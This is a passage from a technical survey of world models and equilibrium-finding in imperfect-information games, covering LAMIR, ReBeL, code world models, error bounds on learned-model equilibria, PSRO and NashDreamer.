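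Suppose the bettor always bets with a king and bets one time in three with a queen. The two cards were equally likely, so after a bet the probability of a king is $1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4$. If the bettor bets without regard to the card, the probability stays at 1/2. The table shows how this affects a caller with a queen, who loses three chips to a king and breaks even against another queen.

| How often the bettor bets a queen | Probability of a king after a bet | Calling earns | Folding earns |
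|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1/2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| half the time | 2/3 | −2 | −2 |
| one time in three | 3/4 | −2.25 | −2 |
| never | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The rules are the same in every row, but the caller should call in the first row and fold in the last two. Modelling the hidden state therefore also requires modelling strategy.

### Planning for hands the player does not hold

A player planning a move in Texas hold'em has to consider deals that their own cards rule out, because the opponent cannot see those cards. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a player who holds two kings. The planner has to work out the opponent's strategy as well as the player's. If it considers only deals that include the two kings, the opponent's strategy becomes a response to those kings, as if the opponent had seen them.

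The same thing happens to the bettor in the four-deal game. If the bettor holds a king and plans only over deals with that king, the bettor will find that a caller with a queen always folds. A bet then wins two chips from a queen, the same as a check, so the bettor seems to have no reason to bet. If the bettor holds a queen and plans in the same way, the bettor will expect the caller to call every bet, and so will never bluff.

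Planning over all four deals gives a different answer. In equilibrium, the bettor bets every king and half the queens, and a caller with a queen calls half the time. Betting a king now wins an average of 2.5 chips from a queen, and the bettor gains an eighth of a chip per game. A bettor who never bluffs gains nothing against a caller who folds every queen.

The value of a bluff also depends on how often the bettor bluffs. If the bettor bets a third of the queens, a caller with a queen should fold, and each bluff loses 0.5 chips on average, compared with 1 for a check. If the bettor bets every queen, the caller should call, and each bluff loses 1.5. To value a bet with a queen, the planner therefore needs to know how often the bettor makes it, and also what the bettor does with kings, because that affects the caller's reply.

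*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a game state that contains no private information, called a public belief state. Its example is a card game in which only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each card they might hold, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for their actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card. With 52 possible cards for each of two players, the state consists of the public events and 104 probabilities.

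The ordinary game is strategically identical to the referee's game if every player knows the others' policies. Real opponents don't announce their policies, so a program has to assume what they are. Brown and colleagues trained their program, ReBeL, to compute equilibrium policies from public belief states, and it defeated a top professional at two-player hold'em.

### LAMIR: look-ahead in a learned model

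ReBeL has the rules of poker built in. Kubíček and Lisý's system LAMIR, from October 2025, learns a model of the game from recorded play. NashDreamer uses its learned model to train policies, whereas LAMIR also uses its model to plan during the game. The model has three parts:

- The representation function compresses a player's information set into a vector.
- The dynamics function takes both players' vectors and both players' actions. It predicts the next pair of vectors, the reward and whether the game has ended.
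- The legal-action function predicts from a player's vector which actions are allowed. The planner needs this because it has no rulebook to consult.

This is a joint-action model, but its state describes what each player knows. During training, a simulator supplies complete games, including both players' information sets. The model starts from a recorded position, receives the actions the players took, and predicts the rest of the game. Training reduces its errors in predicting rewards, endings and legal actions, and moves each predicted vector closer to the representation of the information set that came next in the recorded game.

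#### Clustering the information sets

A plan that covers the public state soon becomes too large. LAMIR therefore groups each player's information sets into at most $L$ clusters per public state. One network outputs $L$ typical information sets for the current public state, and another assigns the player's real information set to one of them. Information sets in the same cluster have similar properties, such as the same legal actions or similar action probabilities under a trained policy. In the largest tests $L$ was 20, so each search started with at most $20 \times 20 = 400$ pairs of clusters, even where the public state was consistent with more than $10^{18}$ states of the game.

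#### Choosing a move

At each turn LAMIR plans as follows:

1. It starts from all pairs of clusters in the current public state and uses the dynamics function to build a tree one joint action deep.
2. At the edge of the tree, each player chooses one of ten variants of a trained policy for the rest of the game. A value network estimates the result for every pair of variants. This gives the opponent a way to respond without extending the tree.
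3. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation runs for 1,000 iterations and computes a strategy for every cluster of both players.
4. LAMIR finds the cluster that contains its real information set and draws an action from that cluster's strategy.
5. In the next public state, it keeps the probability that its own strategy would have led to each of its clusters, and the value that the opponent could have expected in each of theirs. The opponent in the new plan may either play on or accept that value.

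The last step lets LAMIR look for a strategy that concedes no more than the earlier plan did, whatever cards the opponent holds, so it does not need to forecast those cards. This suits a zero-sum game, but it gives a forecaster no estimate of the hidden cards.

#### Results and limits

Kubíček and Lisý tested LAMIR on the bidding game Goofspiel against policies trained with Regularized Nash Dynamics, the method behind DeepNash. These policies were trained for the same number of games as LAMIR but in separate runs, so LAMIR was not playing the policy it had trained with.

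| Clusters based on | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal actions | 54% | 61% | 80% |
| the trained policy's probabilities | 62% | 58% | 62% |

LAMIR won more than half the time in every setting. The 80% result stands out from the others, and each setting had only three LAMIR training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. These games are also too large for anyone to compute a best response. In smaller games where that was possible, LAMIR was harder to exploit than the policy trained alongside it, if it had enough clusters. A version of the board game Oshi-Zumo needed only five clusters, although its largest public state contains 625 information sets.

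LAMIR is meant for games without chance events. Its dynamics function predicts one outcome for each pair of actions, so it cannot represent the deal of a card. Even the prizes in these Goofspiel games appeared in a fixed order. Testing LAMIR on Leduc poker, a game with six cards, required using the real rules to deal the cards.

Clustering also makes the player in the model forget what distinguished the merged information sets, and counterfactual regret minimisation is guaranteed to find an equilibrium only when players forget nothing. A weaker condition extends the guarantee to Goofspiel, but Battleship and Stratego do not meet it. Deeper search takes much more computation. With 20 clusters and 15 actions per player, a tree one joint action deep ends in at most 90,000 positions, before counting the choice of policy variants, and a tree two deep ends in about 20 million.

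### Programs that leave histories out

Two recent programs reached a superhuman level of play without covering the whole public state. Both have the exact rules, so they show what planning requires once a world model is accurate.

Obscuro, by Zhang and Sandholm, plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. As many as $10^{18}$ positions can be consistent with the players' common knowledge. Obscuro stores every position consistent with its own observations, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred for each search. It combines these with its calculations from the previous turn, but drops a position if it knows the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. This would not cause the two-kings error, because the search would keep the other hands that the opponent still considers possible. The dropped positions can matter in theory, but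 Obscuro scored 85% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and was stronger than the top-ranked human.

In Stratego, each side has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of hidden pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program, Ataraxos, by self-play. They then trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using games that the final policy played against itself. During a game, Ataraxos samples arrangements from this belief network, tries its candidate moves against each, and makes one small adjustment to its policy. Every sampled arrangement includes Ataraxos's real pieces, but the simulated opponent follows a policy already trained without seeing them. The search does not compute a new reply by the opponent to those pieces, so it does not repeat the two-kings error.

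Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its belief network was trained only on self-play, so its estimates of Niemeijer's hidden pieces were based on Ataraxos's own strategy. The estimates were accurate enough for Ataraxos to win by a wide margin, but the match did not measure how well they predicted a human's pieces.

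### World models written as programs

LAMIR's learned rules are spread through a neural network. The simulators that a language model wrote for Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind in October 2025 are ordinary Python programs, which the researchers call code world models. The process has three steps:

1. The language model receives the rules in ordinary words and five recorded games of random play. It writes functions for the next state, the legal moves, the observations and the rewards.
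2. Each recorded move becomes a set of unit tests, which check whether the program reproduces what happened.
3. When a test fails, the language model receives the error and revises the program. The system keeps several versions, and tends to revise those that pass many tests or have had few revisions. It stops when every test passes or after 500 attempts.

For games with hidden information, the language model also writes an inference function. It takes one player's observations and actions and produces a complete history that could explain them, including the other players' moves and any hidden cards. The system tests this function by running the history through the program and checking that the player would have seen and done the same things. Finding such histories takes exponential time in the worst case, and *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) studies this problem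 specifically.

#### Possible histories without their probabilities

The tests show that a history is possible but not how likely it is. In the four-deal game, an inference function that always returned a queen after a bet would pass every test. A caller who relied on it would always call with a queen and lose money to a bettor who rarely bluffs.

Lehrach and colleagues formally define the player's belief by assuming that the other players choose uniformly among their legal moves, but add that only the set of possible histories matters for their method. An inference function that followed the uniform assumption exactly would assign probability 1/2 to a king after any bet. Against someone who bluffs one time in three, the caller would then call with a queen and lose 2.25 chips on average, while folding would lose 2. The planning search also uses random play, usually valuing a new position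 by playing it out ten times with every player moving at random.

The search itself can produce the two-kings error. It starts each simulation from a hidden state sampled by the inference function and pools the results for situations that a player cannot tell apart. In the researchers' example, when a player holds a king in a three-card poker game, the search starts only from deals in which the opponent has a jack or a queen. The simulated opponent therefore always faces a king and learns to play accordingly.

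#### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to write the programs and as an opponent that chose its moves directly. The table gives the code world model's results over 100 matches in each seat. The last five games in the table have hidden information. The researchers invented four of the ten games: the two generalised games, plus Quadranto and Hand of War.

| Game | Moving first | Moving second | Forfeits |
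|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100 wins | 100 wins | Gemini 200 |
| Connect Four | 100 wins | 100 wins | Gemini 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 wins, 95 draws | 100 draws | none |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 89 wins, 10 losses | 93 wins, 7 losses | none |
| Generalised chess | 100 wins | 100 wins | Gemini 189 |
| Bargaining (average points) | 8.9 to 3.3 | 8.8 to 4.7 | Gemini 1 |
| Leduc poker (average chips) | −0.03 | +1.55 | none |
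| Gin rummy (average points) | +121 | +123 | Gemini 199, program 1 |
| Quadranto | 91 wins, 8 losses | 75 wins, 18 losses | Gemini 16 |
| Hand of War | 35 wins, 56 losses | 33 wins, 62 losses | Gemini 16, program 50 |

Many of the wins came from forfeits, when a player attempted an illegal move or failed to produce a move. The wins in backgammon and gin rummy provide almost no evidence about strategy. The results in Connect Four, generalised tic-tac-toe, bargaining and Quadranto are better evidence, because Gemini completed most of those games and usually lost.

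Gin rummy was also the hardest game to model. After 500 attempts, the programs correctly predicted only about three quarters of the transitions in new games, and just over half of their inferred histories passed the check. The programs forfeited 94% of games against an opponent that had the true rules and used the same search.

#### When nobody reveals the hidden cards

The tests described so far require recordings that show the hidden cards and everyone's actions. A program learning from its own games online would have neither. For this case, Lehrach and colleagues drop every test that needs hidden information. The inference function proposes a hidden history, the game program generates observations from it, and those observations must match what the player saw. The written rules and the required program structure have to prevent explanations that fit the observations but describe the wrong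 game.

Many hidden histories can fit the same observations. After a lost round of Goofspiel, for example, any higher card the opponent might have bid would pass this test. The inferred histories were less reliable. In new bargaining games, the share that passed the check fell from 100% to 67%, but in Leduc poker it was still 97%.

Playing strength suffered less, and the programs still beat Gemini clearly in Quadranto and narrowly in bargaining. In Hand of War, they did better than the programs built with the hidden cards visible. The researchers suggest that the freedom to invent a simpler hidden state may have helped. But in gin rummy, the program lost on average when it moved second, and it forfeited nearly every game even against an opponent that moved at random.

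### Smaller language models

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model when it wrote these programs, and it could revise them hundreds of times. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write such programs in one attempt. They first trained it on correct programs for 23 games, then used reinforcement learning to reward programs that passed automatic checks. On seven other games, its average score across all the checks rose from 47.3% to 53.2%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 66.7% without this training.

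Inferring hidden histories was by far the hardest part. On the three test games with hidden information, the small model's score for the function that does this rose only from 3.3% to 5.3%, and GPT-4o scored 14%. The small model often left the function empty, sometimes with a comment that the logic was too difficult. Serapio and colleagues did not test the programs in play, so the effect of these failures on strategy is unknown.

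### Wrong beliefs that pass every test

Even a program with a perfect test score can contain a wrong belief function. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5.4 write a program for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the prompt left out the rule about the centre, the program still predicted every change to the board correctly, but it inferred the correct set of possible boards only 18% of the time. The test checked only how the full board changes, so it could not detect mistakes about what the players can see. Lehrach and colleagues' tests that reveal the hidden states also compare observations, so they should catch this mistake.

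Comparing beliefs directly can also fail if the test games are too simple. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show this. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the one safe move at every turn. Any other move loses at once. Players who survive eight turns then guess each other's type, which the moves have revealed. Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that is correct until this final round, where it reports the wrong type.

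On average, one random game in 65,536 reaches the final round. The function passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games. A planner that used it then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct function, although two players with correct functions always draw.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players exposed the error immediately. A planner of the same kind as the one that would use the model generated the replacement game from a trusted copy of the rules. When the program is still learning a game's rules, no such copy exists, so the test games would have to come from real play by competent players.

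## Finding equilibria by play inside a learned model

In Beacon, a planner lost every game because of a function that had passed thousands of checks. Training policies by self-play inside a learned model carries a similar risk, because an equilibrium of the model may not be an equilibrium of the real game. How far it can be from one depends on how large the model's errors are and which moves appear in its training data.

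### The 2ε bound

Let $\hat u_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s average payoff in the model when the players follow policies $\pi$, and let $u_i(\pi)$ be the same player's payoff in the real game. Suppose these never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the policies. If $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium of the model, and player $i$ considers switching to $\pi_i'$, then

$$u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \;\le\; \hat u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat u_i(\pi) + \varepsilon \;\le\; u_i(\pi) + 2\varepsilon$$

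The outer two steps swap a real payoff for a modelled one, each with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The middle step holds because no player gains by switching alone in the model. So no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching alone in the real game, which makes $\pi$ a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues proved this for any number of players in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018). If there are two players and the payoffs sum to zero in both the game and the model, the same argument shows that NashConv, the players' combined gains from switching, is at most $2\varepsilon$.

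The bound can be very loose. Suppose wins and losses in rock-paper-scissors count double when they involve paper, but the learned model leaves out the doubling. Every win or loss that involves paper is then off by 1 point, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound allows each player to gain up to 2 by deviating. The model's equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. In the real game, a player can gain at most 1/3 by deviating from this, which they do by switching to scissors.

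Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, tighten the bound by weighting each error by how often the opponent plays the move concerned:

$$\text{gain}_i \;\le\; 2 \max_{a_i} \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\, \big|\hat u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big|$$

Against a uniform opponent, the average error is 1/3 for rock, 2/3 for paper and 1/3 for scissors, so the bound falls from 2 to 4/3. Another version of the bound lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, and gives exactly 1/3 here. Errors about moves that the opponent never plays in the model's equilibrium do not count.

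### Errors over many steps

A world model predicts one step at a time, so in a longer game $\varepsilon$ has to come from the one-step errors. Suppose a game lasts $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. The model predicts every reward correctly, but at each step it puts up to a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong state after step $h$ can change only the $H - h$ rewards still to come, so

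$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \delta\,\big[(H-1) + (H-2) + \dots + 1\big] \;=\; \delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

If $\delta$ is 1%, the payoff of a ten-step game can be wrong by up to 0.45 points out of 10. In a 100-step game it can be wrong by up to 49.5 points out of 100, and a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium then guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, and in practice many errors partly cancel.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, worked out how many real games it takes to make the errors small enough. Their algorithm, Nash value iteration, repeats four steps:

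1. It estimates the probability of each next state by counting what followed each joint action in earlier games.
2. Working back from the last step, it computes an upper and a lower estimate of the value of every joint action. The two are far apart for joint actions that the players have rarely tried.
3. In each state it picks a coarse correlated equilibrium for these estimates, which is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium.
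4. The players use the resulting policy in one real game, and the algorithm adds the outcome to its counts.

At the end it takes the policy from the round in which the upper and lower estimates were closest, and gives each player their own part of it. For a small target $\varepsilon$, NashConv falls to $\varepsilon$ after about

$$\frac{H^3\, S A B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

games, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $S$ is the number of states, and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions available to the two players. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many games, and doubling the length of the game takes eight times as many. No algorithm can do better than $H^3 S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$, so with five actions each, the gap between what is known to suffice and what is known to be necessary is a factor of 25/10.

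A general-purpose world model takes more data to learn. Liu and colleagues also consider learning the transitions before the rewards are specified. The two players cooperate during exploration and seek out the joint actions with the least data. After about $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ games, any equilibrium of the learned model is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the real game, and using the same data for many reward functions requires only slightly more games. The dependence on $AB$ is unavoidable in this setting because the players cannot skip a joint action that might matter under some later reward. With more players, the known bounds are proportional to the number of joint actions.

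All these results assume that both players see the whole state, so they do not cover poker. They also count states one by one, whereas a neural network may learn about many similar states at once.

### When a move is missing from the data

Nash value iteration chooses which games to play, but a company with only a log of past games cannot, and some moves may never appear in that log.

Suppose a log of a million rounds of the game with paper doubled contains no scissors, so it covers only four of the nine joint actions. Among these, paper beats rock for 2 points and ties with itself, so two players who always choose paper appear to be in equilibrium. In the real game, either player could gain 2 points a round by switching to scissors, so NashConv is 4. The model correctly predicts the outcome of every recorded pair of moves, and another million rounds without scissors would not reveal the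 problem.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, established what a log has to contain. Equilibrium play is not enough. The log must also cover what happens when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other does anything else. They show that this is necessary with a pair of games that differ in one cell. The row player wants a high number and the column player a low one:

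| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

If the unknown number is 0, the equilibrium is Top and Left. If it is 1, the equilibrium is Bottom and Right. Suppose the log contains the other three cells. It then includes the equilibrium of whichever game produced it and lacks only one deviation, but no algorithm can tell from the log which game that was. The players can hedge by each tossing a coin, which gives a NashConv of 0.25 in both games, and no other choice gets below 0.25 in both.

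For a single agent, the log only needs to cover an optimal policy, because the learner can assume the worst about every unrecorded action, avoid it, and still have a best action available. In a game, the unrecorded action may be the opponent's, and the learner cannot avoid it. A cautious player who learns from the log without scissors has to assume a loss of 2 against scissors whatever the reply, so every policy looks equally bad.

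When the log does cover the deviations, caution works again. Cui and Du compute a pessimistic version of the game for each player, solve both, and keep each player's own policy. With $n$ recorded games, NashConv shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* S A B H^3}{n}}$$

where $C^*$ measures how thinly the log covers the deviations. If some deviation would produce a particular joint action in a tenth of games, and the log contains it in one game in a thousand, $C^*$ is at least 100.

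How much of the payoff table the log must cover depends on the equilibrium. If each player has 15 moves and always plays the same one in equilibrium, the log must cover one row and one column, or 29 of the 225 cells. In the game with paper doubled, the equilibrium uses all three moves, so the log must cover all nine cells.

Beacon showed that random games can miss what competent players do. Expert games, however, seldom contain mistakes or the replies that punish them. A program practising inside a model trained on expert games may try such a mistake, and the model has little basis for predicting the reply that would punish it.

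### Empirical games and PSRO

Researchers can also train the missing strategies. This idea comes from empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which analysts derive a game from a simulator because the game is too complex to write down (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*). They choose a few complete policies, let them play one another many times, and enter the average payoffs in a table. The table is an empirical game in which each "move" is a whole policy. For poker, Tuyls and colleagues suggest aggressive, tight and passive styles of play. Researchers have used the approach on auctions, markets and network security for more than twenty years.

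Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, add policies to the table automatically:

1. The policies collected so far play one another, which gives the payoff table.
2. A solver finds an equilibrium of the table, usually a mixture of several policies.
3. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a new policy as a best response to the opponent's mixture.
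4. The new policies join the table, and the loop starts again. It stops when neither new policy improves on the current mixture.

In the game with paper doubled, PSRO might start with a player who always chooses rock. The best response is paper, which becomes the equilibrium of the two-policy table. The best response to paper is scissors, the move missing from the log. The full table then gives the true equilibrium.

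In larger games, filling the table takes a lot of computation, because each entry requires many simulated games and 20 policies on each side give 400 entries. Lanier and colleagues prove that once every policy has played against the opponent's equilibrium policies, errors in the other entries cannot affect what either player could gain by switching within the table. If the equilibrium mixes three policies on each side, this takes $20 \times 3 + 20 \times 3 - 3 \times 3 = 111$ entries. This is the requirement Cui and Du found for logs, applied to whole policies. The equilibrium policies are not known in advance, so Lanier and colleagues' method predicts the unmeasured payoffs and simulates the entries that seem to matter most for the equilibrium.

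### Dyna-PSRO

The other demanding step in PSRO is training the best responses, since each new policy has to learn the game from the beginning. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (Smith and Wellman, 2023) makes this step less demanding by adding a world model. Its algorithm, Dyna-PSRO, trains the model on games that PSRO plays anyway, so the model needs no extra data. New policies then practise in the model as well as in the real game. PSRO already stores the opponents' policies, which supply the opponents' actions in the rollouts.

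Dyna-PSRO first trains a new policy for 10,000 updates using only play simulated by the learned model. After that, a quarter of the policy's training examples are simulated. When the policy collects real experience, it also uses the model to look one step ahead at three candidate actions.

#### Diverse players in Harvest

Smith and Wellman tested whether training on varied opponents produces a better world model. They used Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples in an orchard and apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. They trained seven world models, each on a million steps of play by a different subset of three policies. One policy acted at random and two came from PSRO. The test also included a fourth policy that was absent from all the training data.

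The model trained on the two PSRO policies predicted the players' observations best, but identified only 26% of rewards. Adding the random policy raised this to 37%, although the margins of error overlap. The PSRO policies compete so hard that they strip the orchard, and their games contain few examples of anyone picking an apple. A random player leaves more apples on the trees. A model trained only on the random policy reached 73% reward accuracy, but did so by always predicting that nobody would pick an apple.

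Practice in the model did help against the unseen opponent. A policy trained only in the real game collected 23 apples, one that first practised in the model collected 31, and one that also looked a step ahead collected 44. Looking ahead without practice in the model lowered the result to 10, probably because the policy had not yet learned to estimate the value of the states that the model predicts.

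#### Lower regret from less experience

The full algorithm outperformed PSRO in all three games that Smith and Wellman tried. Running With Scissors is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around collecting items before they meet. Regret here is calculated like NashConv, and one unit of experience is a sequence of 20 steps.

| Game | Dyna-PSRO | PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, symbols as input | 0 after 3.2 million | 5.45 at best within 20 million |
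| Harvest, images as input | 0.89 after 5.1 million | 6.42 at the same point, 2.50 at the end |
| Running With Scissors | 0.002 after 10.6 million | 0.007 after 9.6 million, 0.0035 at the end |

These figures count only switches to policies that one of the two algorithms had already found. A regret of 0 therefore means that neither algorithm had found a better policy, and a best response trained from scratch might still do better.

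Smith and Wellman tried filling in the payoff table for Harvest with world-model rollouts instead of real games, but errors built up over each game and made the predicted payoffs far too inaccurate. The same kind of model was still good enough for training policies, because a policy that learns something false in the model can unlearn it in the real games that follow. Payoffs predicted from rollouts are not corrected in this way.

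### AlphaStar's league

In 2019 DeepMind trained its *StarCraft II* program AlphaStar with a league of agents, to produce the strategies that ordinary self-play leaves out. The main agents trained against one another and against frozen copies of earlier agents, and they faced an opponent more often if it tended to beat them. The league also included agents called exploiters, some of which trained only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while others looked for strategies that the whole league handled badly.

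An exploiter does not have to be a good player. If every agent in a league always played paper, an exploiter rewarded only for beating them would soon learn to play scissors. A player who always chooses scissors is easy to beat, but its games would add the missing joint actions to the record. The main agents would then have a reason to stop always playing paper.

The agents in AlphaStar's league played the real game. Games from such a league would give a world model many more deviations to learn from than games from a single bot, such as the Nexto games MIRA was trained on. If the exploiters trained inside the model instead, some would find errors in the model rather than weaknesses in their opponents, so they would still need to be tested in real games.

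### NashDreamer

NashDreamer, which Holeček and Lisý introduced in September 2026, extends the third version of Dreamer to two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. It collects real games throughout training, so its data change along with the players' strategies. The policies learn from real and imagined games together.

#### One central model and two private records

The central model receives both players' actions and observations, because one player's record is not enough to distinguish the rules from the opponent's behaviour. Like Dreamer, it has a running memory and a compact encoding of the current step. It uses these to predict the reward, whether the game has ended, and each player's observations and legal actions.

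The policies cannot use the central state, because it contains the opponent's cards. Each player therefore has an information-set model, a network that compresses that player's own observations and actions into a vector. Training requires two things of these vectors:

- Each vector must be enough to reconstruct its player's latest observation and previous action.
- The two vectors together must be enough to reconstruct the central state. Holeček and Lisý assume that the two players' records jointly determine everything that has happened, which makes this possible.

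Without the individual requirement, one player's vector might satisfy the joint requirement by itself if that player could see everything. The other player's vector could then leave out information that its policy needs.

#### Imagined play

Imagined games follow the pattern of centralised training with decentralised execution. Each policy chooses an action based on its own player's vector. The central model receives both actions, and each information-set model adds its player's predicted observation to that player's vector.

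NashDreamer's policies depend on the predicted observations, so an error in one prediction becomes part of a player's record for the rest of the game. The original Dreamer, by contrast, uses reconstructed images only to train the model.

Rollouts always start at the beginning of the game, whereas Dreamer starts from any stored situation. The card game with four deals shows why. Suppose the bettor used to bet with every queen and now bets with only one in three. In the stored situations after a bet, the bettor holds a king half the time, but under the current strategy a king is three times as likely as a queen. A caller who practised from the stored situations would learn to call with a queen, even though folding is now better.

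#### What the convergence result assumes

Holeček and Lisý prove that NashDreamer with Regularized Nash Dynamics converges to a Nash equilibrium of the real game if two conditions hold. First, the world model must already match the game exactly, with the same information sets and one state (or several identical copies of it) for each possible history, and must then stay fixed. Second, the learning rule must run exactly, with no sampling error or neural network approximation.

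The real system meets neither condition, because its model keeps changing during training and networks approximate everything. The theorem therefore shows that the design itself does not prevent convergence, but not how close an actual training run will get. The $2\varepsilon$ bound allows more error in the model, but it assumes an exact equilibrium of that model, which self-play only approaches.

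#### The collapse theorem

Training may not favour the exact model that the proof relies on. Dreamer's loss penalises the distance between the code predicted before an observation and the code chosen after it. When a card is dealt, the exact model has to use a different code for each outcome but cannot predict which outcome will occur. With $K$ equally likely outcomes, the distance is $\log K$. The loss includes this distance twice, with weights of 1 and 0.1, so each such deal adds $1.1 \log K$ to the exact model's loss.

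A model can avoid this cost by ignoring the outcome and using the same code every time. It will then predict the consequences badly, but the loss may hardly register the mistake. Holeček and Lisý construct a game that opens with 101 equally likely outcomes, each of which slightly changes one observation and the final reward:

| | Cost of unpredictable codes | Cost of wrong predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
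| Exact model | $1.1 \log 101 = 5.08$ | 0 | 5.08 |
| Collapsed model | 0 | at most 0.25 + 0.69 | at most 0.94 |

The collapsed model has a lower loss than the exact model, so perfect training would produce the collapsed one. The problem also affects Dreamer in single-agent settings. Dreamer has still done well in *Minecraft* and Atari games. Holeček and Lisý attribute this to the kind of randomness in those games, where a random event usually has few outcomes, is mostly predictable from earlier frames, or makes little difference to good play. A deal of cards, by contrast, has many possible outcomes and can decide the game.

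#### Results by game

Holeček and Lisý compared each learning rule with and without the world model, giving both the same number of real games. They trained every version ten times.

In Goofspiel with five cards, NashDreamer reached about the same final NashConv as Regularized Nash Dynamics alone, with far fewer real games. A simpler method, reusing old games from a replay buffer, gave a comparable benefit. The model was more useful in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players discover each other's marks only by trying an occupied square. In that game, NashDreamer needed about a quarter of the real games to match the final result of the version without a model, and it stayed ahead of the replay buffer throughout.

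The table gives NashConv in the two largest games after 30,000 rounds of training, or 1.92 million real games:

| Game | Learning rule | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | Regularized Nash Dynamics | 0.356 | 0.168 |
| | Magnetic Mirror Descent | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| Battleship, 5×5 board | Regularized Nash Dynamics | 1.155 | 1.169 |
| | Magnetic Mirror Descent | 1.022 | 0.817 |

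The model helped one learning rule in each game and made little difference to the other. The most striking result is the fall from 0.356 to 0.168 in Goofspiel. Individual runs varied widely and the two versions' ranges overlap, but with ten runs of each, the difference between the averages is probably not due to chance. A more serious doubt is that these numbers are only lower bounds, because they come from a limited search for opponents that could beat each policy. In two of NashDreamer's ten Goofspiel runs, the opponents trained to beat the policy did worse against it, on average, than the policy does against itself, so the search may have missed real weaknesses.

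The two Goofspiel versions were equally strong when they played each other, with NashDreamer winning 49.7% of the games. This is consistent with the lower NashConv, because a policy can have a serious weakness that a particular opponent does not exploit. In Battleship, NashDreamer with Regularized Nash Dynamics beat every other program, yet its NashConv was the second worst of the five that Holeček and Lisý tested. Its win rate against the version without a model also fell from 66.7% after 10,000 rounds of training to 56.7% after 30,000.

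NashDreamer needed fewer real games than Regularized Nash Dynamics alone to reach a similar NashConv, but about ten times as much experience in total, counting imagined steps. This makes it useful when real games take substantial resources to run, as in tests on a live computer network, but a poor choice for card games that a computer can simulate with very little computation.

#### The failure in Leduc poker

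In Leduc poker, NashDreamer with its usual settings did worse than the same learning rule without a model. The deck has six cards, so there are 30 ways to deal one to each player. An exact model would have a code distance of $\log 30 = 3.4$ at the deal, but Holeček and Lisý measured about 1.5. It was often unclear in the model which cards had been dealt, much as the collapse theorem predicts.

They tried three remedies:

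- Reducing both weights on the code distance brought performance close to that of the replay buffer. The model still sometimes dealt the same card to both players, because its code has two parts that it draws independently.
- A single code with 34 possible values, combined with the reduced weights, performed almost as well. The model identified one player's card at the first turn and the other's at the second. Poker does not work like that, but the difference did little harm to the strategy.
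- Removing the pull on the encoder altogether prevents the collapse in theory. In practice the codes kept shifting during training and the predictions could not keep up. At chance events the model gave 63% of its probability to outcomes that do not exist, and this version ended with the worst NashConv of all.

These tests use only two-player zero-sum games. The convergence proof is also limited to such games, because the guarantee for Regularized Nash Dynamics applies only to them. In a game with several equilibria, even a perfect model would not determine which one the players should learn.

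## Players who predict one another

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins a point if they differ. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 70% probability that the mismatcher will show heads, and both players read it. The matcher shows heads, but the mismatcher expects this and shows tails, so the forecast fails. A forecast of 30% fails in the same way, with heads and tails swapped. Only a forecast of 50% gives the matcher no reason to prefer either side.

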